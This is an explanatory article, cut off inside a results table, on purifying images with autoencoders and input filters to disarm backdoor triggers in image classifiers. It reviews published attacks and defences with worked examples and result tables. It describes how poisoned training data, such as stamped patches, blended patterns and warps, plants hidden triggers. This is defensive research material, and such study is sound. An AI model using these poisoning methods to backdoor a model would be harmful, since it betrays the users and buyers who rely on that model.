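# Reconstructing images to disarm backdoor triggers: autoencoders, image translation and masked autoencoders

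## How can rebuilding an image disarm a backdoor trigger?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the network. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture has a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network gives the label the attacker chose.

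One family of defences changes the input image and leaves the classifier unmodified. A purifier, usually a second neural network, rewrites each image before the classifier receives it and is meant to remove the trigger while preserving the object. The first learned purifier, from 2017, was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. Some later purifiers use masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Diffusion models and fixed operations such as blurring can serve the same purpose.

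### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs move closer to the labels attached to the training images, whether or not those labels are correct. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this in *BadNets*. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, gave them the attacker's label and trained the network on the originals and copies together. A stamped "7" labelled "3" still looks like a 7, so the easiest way for the network to fit that label is to associate it with the stamp.

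On handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's, so a buyer who tests such a network on clean images will find nothing wrong. When the trigger was a single bright pixel and the attack mapped one digit to another, at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a traffic-sign detector, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

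The traffic-sign networks also contained groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A purifier tries to remove the trigger before the image enters the network, and leaves these neurons unchanged.

The attacker may be a company that trains the network for a customer, or someone who publishes a ready-made model for download. Access to the training data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition this way in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, without knowing the model or the rest of its training set. They used a pair of glasses as the trigger and achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000.

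*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) separates dirty-label attacks, which put the trigger on images of other classes and relabel them, from clean-label attacks, which put it only on images that already belong to the target class. The false labels in a dirty-label attack can expose the attacker if somebody inspects the data. The distinction matters less for purification, which happens after the poisoning and depends on how the trigger changes the pixels.

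### What a trigger does to the pixels

Many attacks insert the trigger with one blending formula, which Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, write in this form:

triggered image = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern and m is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. Take four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

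| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Pattern p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch: mask m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch: result | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Blend: mask m | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blend: result | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The first blended pixel, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36.

The patch has erased the values of pixels 3 and 4, so a purifier can only guess them from the surrounding pixels. Because the blend has erased no values, anyone who knew m and p could undo it exactly: (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.20. But the defender knows neither, and has no untouched pixels to work from.

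A local trigger is confined to a small area, and the BadNets patch is the standard example. The attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) also uses a small pattern, in one corner or all four, but it is a clean-label attack, so the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Stamping the pattern on these images does not work well by itself, because the network can classify them by their content and ignore the pattern. Turner and colleagues therefore first distort the images slightly to make them hard to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger.

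A global trigger affects the whole image. In the Blended attack, Chen and colleagues mix a full-size picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the input at the same strength everywhere. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly with one fixed, smooth warp. This moves existing pixels without adding a pattern, so the blending formula does not describe it. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an ordinary rotation or shift. In its rotation experiments, training images turned by 16° received the attacker's label, while those turned by random angles of up to 10° either way kept their true label.

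A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a generator network produces a separate pattern for each image, and the classifier learns to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier still gave the true label to 88.16% of images that carried another image's trigger. Sample-specific triggers can also be local. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a defence against local triggers, includes this attack in its tests and describes the triggers as irregular coloured curves or shapes, often in several fragments.

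An attack's name does not always identify its trigger. The "Blended" attack that Sun and colleagues tested is a faint noise patch in the lower right corner, so a good result against it is evidence about a local trigger but little evidence about the 2017 attack, which blends the trigger into the whole image.

### Why an altered trigger can fail

Small changes to a trigger can make a backdoor attack much less effective. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Moving the square two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, though brightening them had no effect. A purifier may therefore be able to disarm a trigger by distorting it, without erasing it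 completely.

However, Li and colleagues also showed that an attacker can overcome this fragility by randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, so that the backdoor still works when the trigger is shifted or rescaled.

Learned reconstruction also relies on the trigger usually having nothing to do with the object in the picture. A network that rebuilds the picture from what images generally look like is therefore unlikely to reproduce a trigger such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph of a dog. This reasoning does not apply to a rotation, because a sign tilted by 16° is a natural picture and a faithful reconstruction of it is tilted by 16° too. WaNet poses a similar difficulty, since it adds no foreign content for the purifier to leave out.

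### The purifier in front of the classifier

A purifier R processes each image x before it reaches the classifier f, so the system outputs f(R(x)) instead of f(x), without any change to the weights of f. According to Do and colleagues, a good R meets two conditions. It should leave a clean image looking much the same and keep its label, and it should bring a triggered image close to its clean original and restore the true label.

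Removing the trigger conflicts with preserving the object. A perfect reconstruction would also reproduce the trigger, so a purifier has to discard some detail, but discarding too much loses the object. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REFINE* that this conflict arises because a purifier that doesn't know which features belong to the trigger has to alter all of them, including those the classifier needs.

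Rebuilding an image can disarm a trigger without first identifying it. Some other defences search for the trigger by looking for a small mask and pattern that make the model assign clean images to the target class. This works for a simple patch, but when Do and colleagues tried it on the input-aware attack, neither an established method nor three variants of their own recovered the real triggers. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with the Blended attack in their REFINE experiments. Rebuilding also lets the model classify every image, whereas some defences reject inputs that look suspicious.

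A defence can rebuild the whole image or only a suspicious region. Rebuilding the whole image requires no guess about where the trigger is and can at least attempt to remove one that covers the entire image, but it also alters clean images because the output never matches the input exactly. Repainting only a suspicious region leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but the defence has to find the right region, which is impossible when the trigger covers the whole image. Do and colleagues tested Februus, a defence of this second kind, and found that it often removed areas that held no trigger but mattered for the class.

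The defender's access to the classifier also limits which defences are possible. A white-box defender has the weights and gradients, while a black-box defender sees only outputs, as a customer of a cloud service does, and in the strictest case only the final label. A defence that places a purifier in front of f may still need white-box access. Februus, for example, uses the classifier's internal gradients to find suspicious regions. Sun and colleagues call a defence "blind" if it has no information about whether the model or the image is compromised. Such a defence must also do no harm when both are clean.

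### Three measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their true label.

Suppose a defender tests 100 clean images and 100 triggered ones, none of which truly belongs to the attacker's target class. Without a purifier, the classifier labels 94 of the clean images correctly, so clean accuracy is 94%. It gives 99 of the triggered images the attacker's label and one its true label, so the attack success rate is 99% and recovery accuracy is 1%. With a purifier, the classifier labels 89 clean images correctly. Of the triggered images, 4 get the attacker's label, 71 their true label and 25 some other wrong label. Clean accuracy is now 89%, the attack success rate 4% and recovery accuracy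 71%.

Turner and colleagues exclude images of the target class when they calculate the attack success rate. If the attacker's label is "bird", a triggered picture of a bird that the classifier labels "bird" is not a success for the attacker. Counting these images would produce an attack success rate of around 10% even for a perfect defence against a ten-class attack.

The 25 images with some other wrong label count towards neither the attack success rate nor the recovery accuracy, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the purifier has restored the correct labels. For example, a purifier that turned every image plain grey would be useless, but it would bring the attack success rate to zero as long as the classifier didn't give grey images the attacker's label.

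Something close to this happens in practice. Do and colleagues enlarged the patches of a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 and measured one of their whole-image filters, Variational Input Filtering. The last two columns give the fall, in percentage points, from the classifier's clean accuracy without the filter:

| Trigger size | Attack success rate | Loss on clean images | Loss on triggered images |
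|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.52% | 7.70 | 11.27 |
| 11 | 3.89% | 11.07 | 31.07 |
| 17 | 5.41% | 9.13 | 55.60 |
| 23 | 7.22% | 9.77 | 77.73 |

The filter keeps the attack success rate low at every trigger size. But if the unfiltered classifier starts at about 95%, as it did with the smallest trigger, a loss of 77.73 points means that only about one in six triggered images gets its true label. The filter removes the trigger but does not restore the object that the patch covered. Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem either, since it hardly changes as the patch grows. This is a reason to be careful with the main comparisons in REFINE, where Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy and attack success rate but not recovery accuracy.

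The abbreviation "BA" has different meanings in different papers. In REFINE and BATT, it stands for benign accuracy, which is clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues use it for accuracy on backdoored images, which is recovery accuracy, and write "CA" for clean accuracy. For undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers under BadNets attacks, REFINE reports a BA of 91.24% and Sun and colleagues report 0.9%, although the attack succeeds almost every time in both. Do and colleagues use "Trojan accuracy" to mean attack success rate, although the term sounds like recovery accuracy.

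## What did the first autoencoder preprocessor do?

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed their purifier for a hypothetical company that needs pattern recognition in a product and buys a trained network because training a large one can take weeks. The vendor may have fixed the weights in a circuit or locked them to protect the design, in which case the buyer has only black-box access.

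In the running example, someone buys a face recogniser for a locked building. The malicious vendor has trained it to identify a spy as a person with legitimate access, and the buyer never tests it on the spy's face.

In this story, the trigger is the spy's face itself, not a pattern stamped on the image. Liu and colleagues define a trigger as an input from a different distribution than the images the network is meant to handle. They call such inputs illegitimate and the intended ones legitimate. Their experiment follows that definition, which greatly affects what we can learn from it about patches.

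### Printed fours among handwritten digits

The legitimate images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark of greyscale pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a picture of the digit 4 in a computer font. Liu and colleagues chose it because it resembles the handwritten 4s but comes from a different source.

They trained ten backdoored classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 printed 4s. The first learned to label printed 4s as "0", the second as "1", and so on up to "9". An eleventh network had no backdoor. All eleven were small, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), one hidden layer of 300 neurons and ten outputs. On 152 new printed 4s, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label 99.2% of the time on average. Their clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for the clean network.

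The purifier was an autoencoder with three hidden layers and a bottleneck, meaning that the image has to pass through a layer with fewer neurons than it has pixels. Training minimised the mean squared error between each image and its reconstruction:

E(w) = (1 / 2n) · Σ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of the n training images, w is the autoencoder's weights and f(w, xᵢ) is the rebuilt image. Each image is its own target, so the formula contains no labels. Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the 60,000 handwritten digits and no printed ones. They expected it to learn a compact description suited to handwriting, rebuild handwritten digits closely, and distort anything else so badly that the classifier would no longer recognise it as a trigger.

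The autoencoder's rebuilt handwritten digits looked like the originals, but some rebuilt printed 4s were so distorted that a person could not tell which digit they showed. With the autoencoder in front, 90.2% of the printed 4s did not get the attacker's label. Clean accuracy fell from 97.77% to 95.41% on the backdoored networks and from 97.97% to 96.97% on the clean one.

The loss of 2.36 points raised the number of digits the backdoored networks misclassified from 223 in 10,000 to about 459. Liu and colleagues do not explain why these networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as the clean network. One guess is that the backdoored networks had learned a fine distinction between handwritten and printed 4s, which reconstruction then blurred.

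The same paper proposes two other defences. One trains a separate detector for each digit and rejects any input that no detector accepts. The other continues training the suspect network on legitimate images until the backdoor no longer works.

| Defence | Effect on printed 4s | Cost on handwritten digits | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with support vector machines | 72.6% rejected | 13.4% rejected | Labelled images |
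| Detection with decision trees | 99.8% rejected | 12.2% rejected | Labelled images |
| Retraining on 12,000 images | Attack success rate 5.9% | Clean accuracy down about 2 points | Labelled images, weights it can change |
| Autoencoder | Attack success rate 9.8% | Clean accuracy down 2.36 points | Unlabelled images |

On these numbers the autoencoder is not the strongest defence, but it needs no labels, no access to the network's weights and no ability to alter the network. A buyer who has no labels because they bought the network to produce them can still use the autoencoder.

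The autoencoder needs a lot of images, though. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) criticises the 2017 defences for needing between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images on MNIST. The upper figure is the whole MNIST training set, as many legitimate images as the attacker used. In this experiment the buyer did not need labels, but the autoencoder hardly reduced the work of collecting data, and an autoencoder with three hidden layers does not obviously take less compute to train than a classifier with one.

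### What 90.2% means

In one respect, the defence worked better than the headline figure suggests, because the 9.8% that remained after purification is chance level. A network with no backdoor would score exactly 10% when averaged over the ten possible attacker's labels, since any answer it gives matches exactly one of them. For example, if it labels a printed 4 as "9", that matches the attacker's label only when that label is 9.

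A better measure is how often the backdoored networks agreed with the clean one. Liu and colleagues found that, with the autoencoder in place, they agreed on 96.8% of the illegitimate images. This is good evidence that the backdoor had stopped affecting the output in nearly every case. The test set had 1,016 printed 4s, the sum of the 864 from training and the 152 new ones, so it apparently included images the attacker had used to train the backdoor. If anything, that makes the test harder for the defence.

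Neither figure measures recovery accuracy, the share of printed 4s that the networks classified as "4". The average attack success rate would have been 10% and the agreement perfect if all the networks had answered "4" every time, but also if they had all answered "8" every time because the autoencoder had turned every 4 into the same smudge. Liu and colleagues do not report the recovery accuracy, and the illegible reconstructions suggest that the networks often gave answers other than "4".

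This hardly matters for the spy at the door, because the system has no correct name for the spy and any output that keeps the door shut will do. It does matter for a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the car still has to recognize the sign.

### From a whole image to a patch

Liu and colleagues did not test a patch on a handwritten 7, which poses a different problem from a printed 4. Nearly all of the picture is legitimate, so the autoencoder should rebuild nearly all of it well. The only uncertainty is how it would rebuild the few pixels under the patch.

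There are reasons to expect the patch to be easier to remove, and others to expect it to be harder. It may be easier because a bright square looks less like handwriting than a printed 4 does, so an autoencoder trained only on pen strokes is less likely to reproduce it. The corners of MNIST images are also always black, so the autoencoder can learn to output black corners whatever the input, which would remove a patch there without harming the digit.

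However, distorting a printed 4 spoils the whole trigger because the trigger is the digit's shape, while a backdoor that responds to a patch may need only a trace of the patch. The BadNets experiments showed that a single bright pixel can be enough, and an attacker can train the network to respond to altered versions of the pattern. The purifier also has to keep the 7 legible while it removes the patch. The experiment with printed 4s didn't test this.

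A similar doubt applies to the face recogniser. Faces resemble each other more than printed digits resemble handwriting, so an autoencoder trained on a few hundred employees might rebuild a stranger's face well enough for the trigger to pass through.

### Why a bottleneck weakens a trigger

A linear autoencoder gives a simple example of what the bottleneck does. Suppose each image has four pixels and the bottleneck holds one number. The autoencoder uses one fixed direction, u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which has length 1.

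The encoder computes z = u · x, which is half the sum of the pixels. The decoder returns z · u, which sets each of the four pixels to a quarter of that sum, their average brightness. This output is the projection of the image onto u.

| | Input | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Trigger on pixel 1 | (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
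| Genuine detail in pixel 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | 1.2 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |

The plain image comes out unchanged. The trigger adds 0.4 to one pixel in the input and 0.1 to each of the four pixels in the output. Its energy, the sum of the squared changes, falls from 0.4² = 0.16 to 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so 25% remains.

Now suppose that the bright fourth pixel in the last row is part of the picture, such as a headlamp. The autoencoder smears it exactly as it smeared the trigger, so the two outputs are identical. The reconstruction error for the headlamp is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) up to order and sign. This error has an energy of 0.12, so the headlamp loses 75% of its energy, as the trigger did.

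In general, if P is the projection, x the clean picture and t the trigger, the autoencoder turns x + t into Px + Pt. It removes (I − P)t from the trigger and (I − P)x from the picture, where I is the identity, the operation that changes nothing. The same operation, I − P, therefore causes both trigger removal and reconstruction error, and the autoencoder cannot distinguish a bright trigger pixel from a headlamp.

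How much of the trigger survives depends on its direction as well as its size. Adding 0.2 to all four pixels, instead of 0.4 to one, also gives an energy of 0.16, but this change points along u and passes through completely. A trigger of (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) has the same energy and disappears. A bottleneck therefore doesn't protect against a trigger that looks like ordinary variation between images. This may partly explain why WaNet's smooth warp kept a success rate of 34.85% to 76.49% when Do and colleagues re-tested the 2017 recipe on three colour-image benchmarks.

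Widening the autoencoder's bottleneck preserves more of the image, but also more of the trigger. If a linear autoencoder keeps k independent directions of an n-pixel image, a change to a single pixel keeps k/n of its energy, averaged over all pixel positions. At k = n, the autoencoder copies its input and so provides no protection.

A linear autoencoder trained with squared error keeps the directions that carry the most energy in the training images. If genuine images never use some direction, as with the black corners of MNIST, the autoencoder can drop it without reconstructing those images any worse, which also removes any trigger that lies there. Dropping unused directions is the only way to avoid the trade-off in this simple setting, and more varied images leave fewer of them to drop.

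The autoencoder in *Neural Trojans* was nonlinear, with a sigmoid function in its middle layer and rectified linear units elsewhere, so the share of a trigger that survived would depend on the surrounding image. That share also doesn't determine whether the attack fails. In the example, the smeared trigger still adds 0.4 to the image's total brightness, so a neuron that sums the pixels would respond as strongly as before, but one that compares pixel 1 with its neighbours would not respond at all.

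### Later tests on patches

Later researchers tried plain autoencoders on patches, usually as a baseline or to test a new attack. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) used a generator network to create small square patches that vary in pattern and position. They then trained an autoencoder on clean images and placed it in front of the classifier. On MNIST, the autoencoder defended successfully against the attack and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

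The defence did worse on CIFAR-10, where Salem and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 4.8% on clean data and 25% on backdoored data. The 25% figure is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy on backdoored data means the attack success rate, which was close to 100% before the defence. If it means the same here, about three quarters of the triggered images still got the attacker's label. Salem and colleagues blame the weaker results on the amount of detail in the photographs, which makes both clean and triggered images harder to rebuild.

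They also tried shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels and enlarging them again. As in the four-pixel example, this leaves roughly one value for each block of four pixels. It cut the attack success rate only to 57.4% for one version of the attack and 66.5% for another, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 15% in both.

*TrojanZoo* (2020), a software library for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, gives the broadest test of an autoencoder purifier, which it calls Manifold-Projection. The name refers to the idea that natural images lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and that the autoencoder moves a triggered image back onto it. The test used CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored models per attack and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model.

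| Attack | Attack success rate before | After the autoencoder | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 87.3% | 11.9 |
| Adversarial embedding (hides the trigger's trace inside the network) | 95.3% | 90.7% | 11.9 |
| Joint optimisation of trigger and model | 100.0% | 84.0% | 11.0 |
| Latent backdoor (built to survive later fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 57.4% | 11.4 |
| Reflection of another image | 99.8% | 21.2% | 10.8 |

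The BadNets row is the closest to direct evidence about patches, and the defence did poorly there. The autoencoder degraded clean images enough to lower accuracy on them by almost 12 points, yet the attack remained nearly as effective as before. *TrojanZoo* describes the method as seeming "generically effective against all the attacks", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The clean loss hardly changes from row to row, as expected, since the autoencoder does the same thing to clean images whatever the attack. The attack success rate varies enormously, and much of that variation must come from how much distortion each backdoor tolerates. In the same test, the autoencoder cut the success rate by 87.8 points for an attack that attaches a separate module to the classifier to recognise one exact pattern.

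These autoencoders all learned only to copy clean images. A denoising autoencoder has the harder task of recovering a clean image from a copy with random noise added, in the hope that it will treat a trigger as noise too. Kwon (2025), in *Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder*, proposed a version aimed at triggers (other papers cite it as work from 2021). The defender compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images, and treats a difference as a sign of a backdoor.

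In Kwon's own tests, the method detected 91.5% of triggered images on MNIST, 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on legitimate images was 96.1%, 89.6% and 91.2%, respectively. The detection rates don't measure how many triggered images got their true label back.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested both kinds of autoencoder as ordinary purifiers. It points out that the defender can train Kwon's only if they know the trigger's pattern and location, because the training pairs consist of clean images with and without the trigger. This is a serious limitation, since a defender who knew that much could paint over the trigger without an autoencoder.

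The attack in that paper, DoorPing, targets dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a handful of synthetic images. The attacker supplies the synthetic images and optimises a 2 × 2 pixel trigger while making them. These are the results for one classifier design (AlexNet) and one distillation method, with the attack success rate first and clean accuracy second:

| Dataset | No defence | Denoising autoencoder | De-trigger autoencoder |
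|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% / 86.8% | 0.0% / 61.5% | 3.9% / 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 63.5% | 0.0% / 26.4% | 14.5% / 19.1% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 99.9% / 43.8% | 0.0% / 33.4% | 16.9% / 14.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.0% / 75.9% | 0.0% / 41.3% | 12.2% / 14.3% |

The denoising autoencoder stopped the attack completely in all four cases but ruined the classifier's accuracy in most of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 26.4%, where guessing gives 10%. The de-trigger autoencoder was less effective at stopping the attack and reduced accuracy more, even though it used inside information about the attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* attributes the damage to the autoencoder removing useful information along with the trigger.

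These classifiers are an extreme case, however. Each was trained on ten synthetic images per class and was already weak before purification, so it probably performed poorly on blurred inputs. The losses of 5 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 in the other two studies are a better guide to how much a plain autoencoder harms an ordinary classifier.

The zeros in the table don't hold in every case either. With a different classifier design, the attack on STL-10 still succeeded every time after denoising, although clean accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.3%. Denoising also sometimes raised the success rate of a simpler attack that had mostly failed without it, in one CIFAR-10 case from 10.5% to 32.0%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier gave many badly reconstructed images the attacker's label for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

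## How can an autoencoder be trained to discard triggers?

A plain autoencoder leaves out a trigger only because it cannot copy everything, so the result depends heavily on how well it copies. Do and colleagues tried four filter designs on CIFAR-10, each able to reproduce images more closely than the one before, against an attack that uses small patches. As before, both losses are percentage points below the unfiltered classifier's clean accuracy:

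| Filter design | Attack success rate | Loss on clean images | Loss on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest copier) | 5.96% | 40.02 | 41.10 |
| B | 2.74% | 9.23 | 13.37 |
| C | 2.52% | 7.70 | 11.27 |
| D (strongest copier) | 100.00% | 0.27 | 84.83 |

Filter A blurs the photographs so badly that the classifier gets nearly half of them wrong. Filter D has skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the bottleneck, and it copies the trigger along with the rest of the image.

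A defender who compared these filters only on clean images would choose D, the only one that gives no protection. Do and colleagues therefore looked for training objectives that make an autoencoder more likely to drop triggers. One limits how much information about the image passes through the bottleneck, and the other trains the filter on artificial triggers.

### The three terms of Variational Input Filtering

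Variational Input Filtering uses a variational autoencoder, which samples the numbers in its bottleneck at random. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the bottleneck. The network draws each number from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the resulting vector z.

The defender trains the filter R on clean images with known labels y, and minimises

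L(x, y) = −log p(y | R(x)) + λ₁ · ‖R(x) − x‖ + λ₂ · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the classification loss, where p(y | R(x)) is the probability the suspect classifier assigns to the true label of the rebuilt image. The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but training the filter requires backpropagating gradients through them, so the defender needs white-box access. The 2017 autoencoder needed neither this access nor labels.

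The second term is the reconstruction distance, which keeps the rebuilt image close to the original. Without it, the filter could output any image that the classifier labels correctly. For clean images of the attacker's target class, the filter could even reduce the classification loss by adding the trigger.

The third term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with p(z), a standard Gaussian that is the same for every image. For a single number in the bottleneck it equals

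½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If the encoder outputs those values for every image, the decoder receives pure noise, with no information about the image. To distinguish images, the encoder has to move the means away from zero or shrink the variances, and either change increases the third term.

### What the KL term limits

Do and colleagues justify this term with an identity. Averaged over the clean images,

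mean of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information, the amount that z reveals about x, and q(z) is the distribution of z over all the images together. The proof takes a few lines, which *PRI-VAE* (2020) sets out in full. Multiply and divide by q(z) inside the logarithm, and it splits in two:

log [ q(z|x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / p(z) ]

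The average of the first part is the mutual information, and the average of the second is the remaining divergence. Neither can be negative, so the KL term is an upper bound on the information that z holds about the image. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) points out that the bound exceeds the true value by exactly KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

Suppose the encoder gives one number in the bottleneck a variance of 0.25 for every image, while the number's mean follows a Gaussian with variance 0.75 across images. The two variances add up to 1, so q(z) is a standard Gaussian and the gap is zero. The average KL term is ½ · (0.75 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. The number can therefore carry roughly as much information to the decoder as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

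The decoder receives only z, so the rebuilt image can't contain more information about the original than z does. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *λ-VAE* (2026) also applies to the random bottleneck. The limit does not apply to filter D, because its skip connections bypass z. Do and colleagues found that D's KL term was almost zero while the filter copied everything, and that changing λ₂ did not change its attack success rate.

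### Why the trigger may survive anyway

The identity measures the number of bits, regardless of what they describe. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) points out that, for such models in general, fixing the amount of information in a representation leaves only a "hope" that it is the most useful information.

Like the plain linear autoencoder, a linear variational one keeps the directions in which the training images vary most, as Lucas, Tucker and colleagues proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019). Suppose that clean images vary independently in three directions, and that the weight on the KL term makes it worthwhile to tolerate a squared error of up to 0.5 in each. The best linear filter then treats them as follows:

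| Variance among clean images | Information kept | Share of an added trigger that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.5 bits | 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0% |

The information is ½ log₂(variance / 0.5), and the surviving share is 1 − 0.5 / variance. A trigger in the third direction disappears, while one in the first passes through almost intact. A larger λ₂ would weaken the trigger in the first direction further, but it would also weaken the picture.

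The bound is also limited because it is an average over clean images, and the filter is trained without triggered ones. The loss therefore does not prevent the encoder from sending more information than usual when an image contains a trigger.

When Do and colleagues varied λ₂ from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, low values left both clean accuracy and attack success rate high. They chose 0.003 because it gave the best recovery accuracy. A real defender could not tune λ₂ this way, because measuring recovery accuracy requires triggered images. But 0.003 also worked best on their other datasets, so a defender has some reason to use it without tuning.

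### Adversarial Input Filtering

Adversarial Input Filtering trains the filter against a second network, a generator. The generator produces a mask m and a pattern p, and the usual blending formula combines them with a clean image x into a synthetic triggered image x̃. Training rewards the generator when the suspect classifier assigns x̃ to a target class k, and also when the classifier still outputs k after the filter has rebuilt x̃. A penalty on the size of m discourages large triggers.

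The filter's own loss has four terms. Two are the classification loss and reconstruction distance on the clean image, as before. The other two apply to the triggered image:

−log p(y | R(x̃)) and ‖R(x̃) − x‖

The second of these compares the rebuilt triggered image with the clean x, so an autoencoder that copied x̃ would be penalized for every trigger pixel it reproduced. As the filter learns to remove one kind of synthetic trigger, the generator has to produce another.

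The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger. Because the classifier has a backdoor, patterns that work like the attacker's are among the easiest ways for the generator to succeed. The generator may also find patterns that exploit ordinary weaknesses of the classifier, and the filter learns to remove both kinds. According to Do and colleagues, this filter can therefore discard only potentially malicious information, whereas the variational filter discards fine detail of every kind.

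The game breaks down if the generator can make its triggers as large as it likes. A mask that covers most of the image defeats any filter, because too little of the original remains to rebuild it from. Do and colleagues saw the masks grow during training despite the penalty. The filter then got worse at restoring triggered images, and its reconstructions of clean images suffered too. They therefore added a hard limit δ:

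m stays as it is if ‖m‖ ≤ δ; otherwise it becomes δ · m / ‖m‖

δ was set to 0.05, so a mask with a norm of 0.20 shrinks to a quarter of its strength. A smoothed version of this rule performed about the same.

The limit reduced the loss of clean accuracy in all ten comparisons on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of German traffic signs (the GTSRB benchmark), but it sometimes allowed more attacks to succeed. When the attacker blended whole pictures into the traffic-sign photographs, the attack success rate was 7.47% with the limit and 0.92% without it.

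### Results on four datasets

Do and colleagues tested both filters on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Three of the attacks extend older ones by using several triggers instead of one: BadNets-style patches, random noise blended over the whole image, and other pictures blended over the whole image. The remaining two are the input-aware attack and WaNet. The attacks succeeded nearly every time on undefended classifiers. Each cell gives the attack success rate after the variational filter, then after the adversarial one:

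| Dataset | Patches | Blended noise | Blended pictures | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.36% / 3.80% | 0.04% / 0.15% | 0.11% / 0.11% | 1.25% / 1.14% | 0.48% / 0.15% |
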